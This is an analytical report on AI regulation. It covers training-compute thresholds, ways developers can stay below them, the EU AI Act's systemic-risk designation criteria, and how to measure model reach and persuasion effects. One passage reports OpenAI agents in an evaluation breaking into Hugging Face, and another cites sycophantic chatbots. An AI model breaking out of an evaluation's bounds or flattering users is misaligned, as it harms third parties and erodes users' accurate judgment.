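# Deployment-Scale Triggers and Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation

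## How training-compute thresholds work and what they leave out

Governments have to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) models to regulate closely, because supervising every model would overwhelm both regulators and developers. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have mostly selected models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer that uses more than a set number, called a training-compute threshold, takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.

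An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, computers pass huge quantities of data through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs.

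Training and inference both use computation, or "compute", which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares total FLOP to the distance a car has covered. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model answers so many questions that its inference compute can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

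Public debate tends to conflate three parts of these laws. The trigger is the property that brings a model or company under a legal duty, such as training compute or number of users. The threshold is the value at which the duty begins to apply, such as 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The duties are what the company must then do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advise regulators to decide which risks they want to counter and which models could pose them before choosing a metric, a value and a set of requirements. Separating the three parts makes it easier to tell which one a complaint is about. If a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers too many models, a legislature can raise it and keep the trigger. But changing the threshold won't help if compute no longer distinguishes risky models from harmless ones.

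### Estimating training compute

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. To process a token, the computer multiplies by each parameter about once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is close to this size, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

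Anyone who knows the hardware can check the answer by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. The example model would need roughly 190,000 chip-weeks at that speed, and more in practice, because chips run below full speed in real training.

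The formula covers pre-training, the long first run on general data. Developers then do post-training, which includes fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's behaviour or abilities), and there is no agreed standard for how much of this counts toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of pre-training compute and because downstream companies fine-tune the same model many times, so a new count for every version would be a heavy burden. In contrast, a recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the cumulative total.

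### The lines and the models above them

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Models with these capabilities are classified as posing systemic risk, the category with the heaviest model duties. The European Commission can also place models below the threshold in this category. California and New York include a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in their definitions of a frontier model and impose more duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

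President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first such threshold, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on returning to office. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill whose threshold combined more than 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and in his veto message he questioned whether the law should look at cost and computation at all, rather than at a system's actual risks.

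Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed each threshold. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Among the models with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method with an average error of a factor of 2.2. An estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 made this way therefore cannot establish whether a model exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold.

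*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers would grow. Kumar and Manning projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1 times a year, assigned 40% of it to training released models (30% from 2027), and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets, count all models released by the end of each year.

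| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within its intervals. This is a modest test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their data also leave out less notable models, which biases the medians downwards. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80.

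Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the 10^26 forecasts may be too high. On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that pushed the frontier of AI capability, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). If other leading developers train in the same way, training runs have not grown with total compute as quickly as both forecasts assumed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers a partial explanation: the big companies have put a great deal of compute into experiments to find better training recipes.

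The disclosure came during a dispute over where the US should set its threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this is about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models and would burden smaller firms (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). McCandlish's numbers weaken the first part of that objection, since at least some frontier models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. The burden on smaller firms depends partly on the price of compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting enough compute for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. The cost of compute halves roughly every two years, so more companies will be able to afford training runs that reach the threshold.

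### The case for training compute, and five tests

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of training compute as a trigger. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its training compute increases. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because people can misuse a more capable model for worse purposes and will rely on it in more settings. They accept that each link is loose and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

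The other arguments for training-compute thresholds are practical. Training compute is a single number that a developer can calculate easily. Because companies plan large training runs carefully, they can estimate it before training starts and know it well before release. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the threshold, while using the same methods, gets a weaker model. An outside party such as a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold spares universities and small firms that can't afford large training runs, though this is an argument about fairness more than about finding risky models.

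Leaving cost aside, these arguments convert into five tests that apply to any trigger:

1. Risk: does the measured fact rise and fall with the harm the law is trying to prevent?
2. Measurement: can a company work out its number cheaply, and would two honest people get the same answer?
3. Timing: is the number available before release, while the company can still add safeguards?
4. Evasion: can a company bring the number down without making the model less dangerous?
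5. Verification: can an outsider check the number without taking the company's word for it?

Training compute does best on timing. It can be measured well for pre-training but less well for later stages, because Heim and Koessler would report a different total from the EU for the same model. It can be verified when a developer rents its chips, but a company that trains in its own data centres has no independent provider to ask. Epoch AI's long list of estimates shows how little the public can confirm today.

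Most of the argument concerns the risk and evasion tests. Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as an "initial filter" to identify which models regulators should examine. Capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks) would then determine the safeguards.

### The objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, criticised the whole approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites this judgement first in its own list of weaknesses. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy summary of the essay, argues that compute is not the same as capability, because better data, architectures and post-training improve a model without a matching rise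 in compute. It adds that capability is not the same as risk, because harm also depends on where people deploy a model and what safety work went into it. The summary contrasts AI with medicine, where a threshold for low birth weight has a direct and well-documented relation to harm.

Cohere's examples include Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but scores below Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it appears, because parameter count is only one factor in the formula above and Llama-3 8B is the newer model, so part of the gap reflects progress in methods over time. Cohere develops language models and has an interest in where the threshold is set.

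Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misreads the purpose of thresholds, since a filter may be crude if closer examination follows. This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, because an evaluation can clear them with modest effort. It is a much weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because no later step in the process examines them.

The number of dangerous models that fall below the thresholds depends largely on progress in algorithms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that improvements in language-model algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, or a factor of 16 over three years. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in late 2026, which is below the EU threshold as well as the American ones. This calculation extrapolates from an old estimate,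 but McCandlish also attributes much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms, and says progress may speed up as AI systems do more of the algorithmic research.

McCandlish also argued that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR published an investigation of the incident that August. If McCandlish is right, the incident would be a very good example of a dangerous model falling below the threshold. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, which makes the claim hard to check.

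A regulator can respond to this drift by moving the threshold. Kumar and Manning examined a rule covering every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date. They found that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would suit a small agency. But a model would drop out of the rules once the frontier moved on, whether or not society had become any better at coping with the dangers it poses.

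Updating the threshold would not resolve another objection, which writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter raised together in 2025. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, so a simple total worked. Developers have since moved towards methods that yield far more capability per FLOP. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a hard maths contest, through reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers) that used a fifth of the compute of the original pre-training. Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore post-training is also outdated, because they assumed it used about 1%.

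Some compute that improves a model is left out of the total. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and most rules count the student's training compute but not the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists four ways a developer can reach high capability while staying under a compute threshold. The first is to fine-tune a model trained just below the threshold, under any law that doesn't count fine-tuning. The second is to use an existing model as a teacher, which may cut the compute needed by a factor of up to ten, so a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could match a model that would otherwise have taken 2 × 10^25. The third is model expansion, in which the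 developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting again, saving 20 to 76% of the compute. The fourth is to use more compute for inference, since a model that works longer on each answer can match one trained with more compute.

To close these gaps, Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, and adjust the totals of reused and expanded models for the compute saved. These changes would help prevent evasion but make compute harder to measure. Instead of reporting the compute it used, a company would have to estimate how much another method would have used, and two honest engineers could easily disagree about that estimate.

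### What falls below the line

The objections leave four kinds of model or use that a training-compute threshold tends to miss.

Training-compute thresholds can leave out models that took modest compute to train but have very many users. A model's popularity depends on price and speed as well as capability, although Heim and Koessler expect capable models to be the popular ones. Developers distil small models because they are cheap to run. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini all probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, but OpenAI sold them as mainstream products. An error in such a model can affect many people. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest combining compute with the number of users, while noting that nobody knows that number before release.

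Training-compute thresholds can also miss modified models. Fine-tuning an existing model typically uses under 1% of the original compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, but may change the model's behaviour a great deal. The EU begins to treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only when the modification uses one-third of the original compute.

A deployed system can also become more capable after training if its operator lets it run longer on each task or gives it tools. Anthropic's Claude Code, which connects a Claude model to files, databases and other software, is much better at programming than the model alone, but training-compute totals do not reflect the difference.

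Training-compute thresholds can also miss small models with dangerous specialized capabilities. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its main one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The EU, California and New York laws set no lower threshold for biology.

Some systems that cause grave harm use so little compute that no threshold could be low enough to cover them. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (Van der Geest, 2025) describes the risk-profiling system that the Dutch tax agency used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The simple algorithm scored people on attributes such as dual nationality and income, and it needed only modest computing power. It discriminated against minorities and low-income families. The agency pursued people for debts they did not owe, families were separated,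 and some of those wrongly flagged took their own lives.

Van der Geest concludes that regulators should judge systems by their effects on people. Heim and Koessler would not dispute this case, since they argue that discrimination in public services calls for rules on how an agency uses AI, whatever the size of the model. The Dutch system was not a general-purpose model, and a compute threshold low enough to cover it would also have covered many harmless programs. A threshold based on the number of users would have missed it too, because officials used the system and the families it harmed only received letters.

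## How the EU AI Act designates a model as a systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk even if the model falls below the Act's training-compute threshold. The Commission decides case by case and can consider how many businesses and people use the model. Articles 51 and 52 set out the procedure, and Annex XIII lists the criteria. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left these provisions unchanged.

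The classification adds duties for the model's provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Providers of free and open-source models also lose their exemption from documenting the model for regulators and for companies that build on it.

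Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model is classified as a systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", based on the criteria in Annex XIII.

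### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Under the presumption in Article 51(2), a model above the compute threshold is classified as a systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run, because they have to allocate the chips in advance. A company that plans to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, possibly before the run begins. It has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain its method.

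A provider whose estimate is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold must keep tracking the compute it uses on the model. The Commission treats any work the provider does on a model after pre-training as part of the same model, even after release. For example, a company that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and must notify the Commission.

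When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the tools the model will use. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

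A provider can't leave the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This seems right, since a provider that escaped the duties because of its safeguards would have no duty under these rules to maintain them.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider has a right to respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. However, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

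For models above the threshold, this procedure resembles the "initial filter" that Heim and Koessler recommend. It works less well below the threshold. In principle, point (a) covers any model with high-impact capabilities, including one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. But the Commission recognises a duty to notify only when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or a provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A company with a very capable model just below the threshold has no duty to report it, so the Commission has to find the model itself.

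The definition of high-impact capabilities creates a further gap because it compares each model with the most advanced models of the day. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that the level is not fixed. Algorithmic progress can give a model trained below the compute threshold a capability that once required far more compute. That model would probably not count as having high-impact capabilities either, because the most advanced models will have improved in the meantime. If the capability was dangerous when it was new, it may well still be dangerous. Kumar and Manning's sliding threshold has the same weakness.

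### Designation by Commission decision

The Commission can also put a model in the category by its own decision, called a designation. Under Article 52(1), for example, it can designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, shows that the power also covers models whose status nobody had previously known. The provider's duties then date back to the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider for failing to notify.

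The more important power for models below the threshold is in Article 52(4), which lets the Commission designate a model based on Annex XIII. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement of the Act. It does not have to designate a model after an alert. If the Commission designates a model, the provider's duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

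When a model is designated because of its number of users, any testing the law requires will come after the model has spread, since a model must be on the market for some time before many people use it. The Commission interprets "model" broadly, so the duties also apply to later updates by the same provider, which reduces the problem a little.

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. It allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Article 52(4) therefore applies mainly to models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. It probably would not cover a dangerous model that can only design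 proteins, because that model's abilities are also too narrow.

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must consider seven criteria when deciding whether to designate a model. Two concern deployment (how widely providers have made the model available and how many people use it), and a third partly does.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers | Concerns deployment? |
|---|---|---|
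| (a) Parameters | Number of parameters in the model | No |
| (b) Data | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | No |
| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or estimates of training cost, time or energy | No |
| (d) Modalities | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | No |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Range of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Partly |
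| (f) Reach | Impact on the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Yes |
| (g) End users | Number of registered end users | Yes |

The annex sets no weights and no minimum score, so the Commission has considerable discretion. The first three criteria overlap. Training compute (c) grows with both the number of parameters (a) and the size of the training data (part of b), so a model with few parameters and little training data will also have low training compute. A distilled model with millions of users would almost inevitably rank low on all three, so the case for designating it would have to come from the other four criteria.

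Criterion (e) may be the most useful. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. This matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software and get much of their ability from their tools. But access to tools is only partly a property of the model, because the provider may supply some tools and the companies that deploy the model may add others without the provider's knowledge.

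### What 10,000 business users establish

Criterion (f) contains the only number in the annex. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market due to its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users based in the EU. This presumption has a very different effect from the one at 10^25 FLOP, so it is not a second threshold of the same kind.

Passing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, which alone are enough to classify it as a systemic risk. Passing 10,000 business users creates a presumption about one of seven criteria, so the Commission still has to consider the others before deciding. Recital 111, part of which appears in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls this "an overall assessment of the criteria".

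A company that trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and sells it to 12,000 businesses in the EU does not have to notify the Commission and initially has none of the systemic-risk duties. If the Commission assessed the model, it could presume, without a market study, that the model has a high impact because of its reach. It would then consider the model's benchmark results, its tools, the number of end users and the remaining criteria. If it designated the model, the systemic-risk duties would begin on the day the company learned of the decision. If the company had used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have had to notify the Commission even with no business users.

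The annex counts only registered businesses established in the EU. The model must have been "made available" to them, which may not mean that they used it, and a provider could argue that thousands of registered firms have never sent the model a request. The annex gives no number for end users, so a chatbot with 50 million individual users and few business customers gets no presumption either way. The Joint Research Centre, or JRC (2025), the Commission's science service, has gathered expert work on when models might pose systemic risks, but the annex contains no method for measuring reach.

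### Whether reach alone is enough

The Act supports arguments both for and against the Commission designating a model as a systemic risk because of its popularity. The question would arise for a cheap chatbot model that has tens of millions of European users but performs well below the best models.

The case for designating a model because of its reach, even if it lacks high-impact capabilities, rests on the wording of Article 51(1)(b), which covers models with equivalent "capabilities or an impact". If every designated model needed high-impact capabilities, the words "or an impact" would have no effect. The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations in its preamble, support this reading. Recital 111 treats significant impact on the EU market due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and recital 110 describes systemic risk as growing with both capabilities and reach. It would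 also be odd for legislators to write a special presumption about business users if reach could never be enough for designation.

The Commission's guidelines provide some support for this view. Under them, a provider that has convinced the Commission that its model lacks high-impact capabilities may still face designation later under Annex XIII. This makes most sense if something other than capability can justify a designation, although the model could also have become more capable in the meantime.

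The argument against designating a model on reach alone rests on the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. On this reading, capability is always necessary, and reach only helps to show that the risk is large enough to matter. The definition applies to designation too, since Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model "as presenting systemic risks". Recital 111 can't remove the capability requirement, because in EU law a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it.

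The Commission's guidelines also support, more directly, the view that a model without high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk under the Act. Citing Article 3(65), the Commission accepts that a provider can show its model poses no systemic risk by showing that it lacks those capabilities. If that rules out systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, it is hard to see why it wouldn't do so below. *AI Act* (2025), a summary from the European Parliament's research service, similarly describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities, though one sentence in a summary is weak evidence about a disputed clause.

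Point (a) mentions only high-impact capabilities, so designation can depend on how an "equivalent" impact is interpreted. One interpretation is that the model must affect the market as much as a frontier model does, whatever the cause. A narrower interpretation is that the impact must be of the kind that advanced capabilities produce, which popularity alone does not show.

Under the reading that fits most of these provisions, wide reach can lower the capability a model needs for designation but can't replace it. The Commission could then designate a model somewhat behind the frontier because a large part of the economy depends on it, but not an outdated chatbot just because it is popular. This reading gives "or an impact" a smaller role than the words suggest, so a court might well reject it. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice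 of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing its cases carefully. Small models distilled from frontier models often perform well for their size, so the Commission could rely on benchmark results as well as user numbers to designate them. The dispute matters most for old or weak models with very many users. Their mistakes and biases can affect a large population, even though better models can do nearly everything they can.

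### Reassessment and changes to the criteria

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII once six months have passed since the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. A sharp fall in users could be such a reason if the designation relied on reach. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 contains no similar procedure for models that entered the category through the compute presumption. Their providers can argue against the classification when they notify the Commission.

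The Commission can also change the rules through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance as algorithms or hardware improve, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. Article 52(4) allows it to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. Under the version of Article 97 in the EU's 2026 amendments, these powers last for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also block a delegated act within three months of receiving it, and can extend that period by three more.

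The Commission could use these powers to make the deployment criteria more precise. It could define "business user", change the figure of 10,000 or add a figure for end users. It might also include the number of users in the main threshold, since recital 111 allows thresholds to take account of how many people a model may affect. That would be close to Heim and Koessler's suggestion to combine compute with the number of users. But the Commission can't settle the dispute about reach this way, because its power to adopt delegated acts does not cover the definitions in Article 3.

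### The record of designations

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. By early December 2026, no published list or Commission announcement of a designation under Annex XIII had come to light. The Commission may still have designated a model, because a designation takes effect when the provider learns of it and the public could find out some time later.

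The Commission has also had little time to gather the facts it would need. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Articles 51 and 52 do not require providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify the Commission or report their user numbers, so the Commission may need such requests to learn how many businesses have access to a model.

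## Counting the people who use a model

Annex XIII does not include a way to measure reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. Four outside researchers wrote the study for the JRC, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

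Röttger and colleagues count people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send requests to the model. They leave out people who are exposed to the model only indirectly, such as those who read an article it wrote or whose email passes through its spam filter, because nearly everyone online comes across the output of the major models. Including indirect exposure would give each of those models about the same count, which could not help a regulator choose between them.

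The narrow definition makes the count usable, but it excludes some of the people a model can harm most, such as job applicants whose CVs a model ranks or the Dutch families in the childcare-benefits case.

### Harms that grow with use

Röttger and colleagues are concerned with harms that appear only when many people use the same model. A chatbot influences what information its users see and how that information is framed. The effect on one person may be tiny, but across millions of users it could shift what a society believes.

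Most of the examples are biases. A model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it could sway voters. A model that falls back on gender stereotypes in creative writing could reinforce them, and one that assumes American customs could make cultures more alike and serve other groups worse. Other examples include misinformation, such as misleading answers about climate change.

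The argument depends on the biases pointing the same way. If people read a hundred newspapers with different slants, the slants partly cancel out. A single model gives its users much the same slant, so less of it cancels out.

A model can cause these harms without being near the frontier, so it matters whether the Commission can designate a model based on its reach alone. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports the stricter reading of the Act, under which the Commission can't.

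Röttger and colleagues also think that harms from reach are probably less severe than those a highly capable model could cause, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But experts disagree about how likely the harms from capability are, whereas harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now" because people already use these models so widely. Harms from reach also come from ordinary use, so blocking malicious users does little to prevent them.

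This can be true only if ordinary use of a chatbot changes what people believe and the changes last long enough to add up. Researchers have some evidence of immediate changes but much less evidence about whether they last.

### Evidence that chatbots change opinions

The most relevant experiment tested a chatbot that had not been asked to persuade anyone. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely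 liberal).

The average score was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading GPT-4o's default summaries. This gap of 0.1 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving by one point while nobody else moved. For a model with 5 million users, that would be half a million people. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to frame the events in a liberal way, the gap was 0.21.

That calculation assumes much more than the experiment showed. When the researchers analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no statistically significant effect on any group, and further tests moderately supported there being no effect. Participants answered right after reading, and the main experiment covered only two events and one model. Wikipedia's summaries may themselves be slanted, so the gap doesn't show how far GPT-4o is from neutral. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden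 bias*, a research news release, senior author Daniel Karell called the effects modest but suggested they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts, which the experiment did not test.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models that were instructed to persuade nearly 77,000 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Post-training and instructions affected persuasiveness more than model scale did, and there was a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. Kobi Hackenburg, who worked on the study, said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that fine-tuning can make very small models as persuasive as massive ones. This is good evidence that a model can influence opinion without exceeding a training-compute threshold.

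Persuasion can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers recruited 14,779 UK adults and had models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 encourage them to support a cause. The conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour, such as whether participants signed a real petition with their name and email address.

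These experiments show what a chatbot can do when its operator wants to persuade people, and most providers say they do not want to. The results are still relevant to a model's reach, because an operator can change the instructions for every user at once. Shu and colleagues mention that xAI's Grok produced racist and antisemitic material after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims.

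Chatbots may also harden the opinions people already have. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), an overview of research on chatbots, flattering chatbots validate users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do, and users trust them more. This bias pushes different users in different directions, so it could make a society more divided without changing its average opinion.

Political bias matters most in conversations about politics, which are a minority. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed public collections of AI conversations and found that people who raised politics mostly wanted help with a practical task. These collections are not a representative sample of AI users, and the study could not determine whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

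People sometimes change their minds because they learn something, so a change of opinion is not always a harm. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how opinions change after a chat to how they change in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. A regulator would need some standard like this to distinguish manipulation from education.

### Errors at scale

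Factual errors are easier to identify than bias. Google's search results include AI Overviews, answers written by its Gemini models. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi tested them for The New York Times on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

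Search Engine Land applied the remaining 9% to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But the estimate assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that ordinary searches are as difficult as the test questions. If only one search in ten produced an Overview and only 1% of those were wrong, there would be about 570,000 wrong answers an hour, which is still a lot. Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results.

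AI Overviews are also a hard case for the definition of reach. People who search on Google enter an input and a model responds, so they seem to count as users, even if they only wanted a list of links.

### What a provider would count

A company can count users most accurately when people have to register. It would count the registered users who send more than N requests to a specific model within a period T, such as a month. One account is usually one person, and the company probably tracks the number of active users already. It can also identify users in the EU fairly easily.

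If a service does not require registration, the company would count the IP addresses that send more than N requests. This is less accurate because one person may use different addresses at home, at work and on a phone, while everyone in an office may share one.

Other companies' software usually connects to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets it send requests automatically. API customers almost always need an account, so the model's provider would count the accounts that send more than N requests. Röttger and colleagues prefer this to counting API keys, the passwords that software uses to connect, because one customer can create many keys. They also reject counting requests, because one customer can send very many. But one account may belong to a company whose app has a million users, so they would also require that company to report how many users it has.

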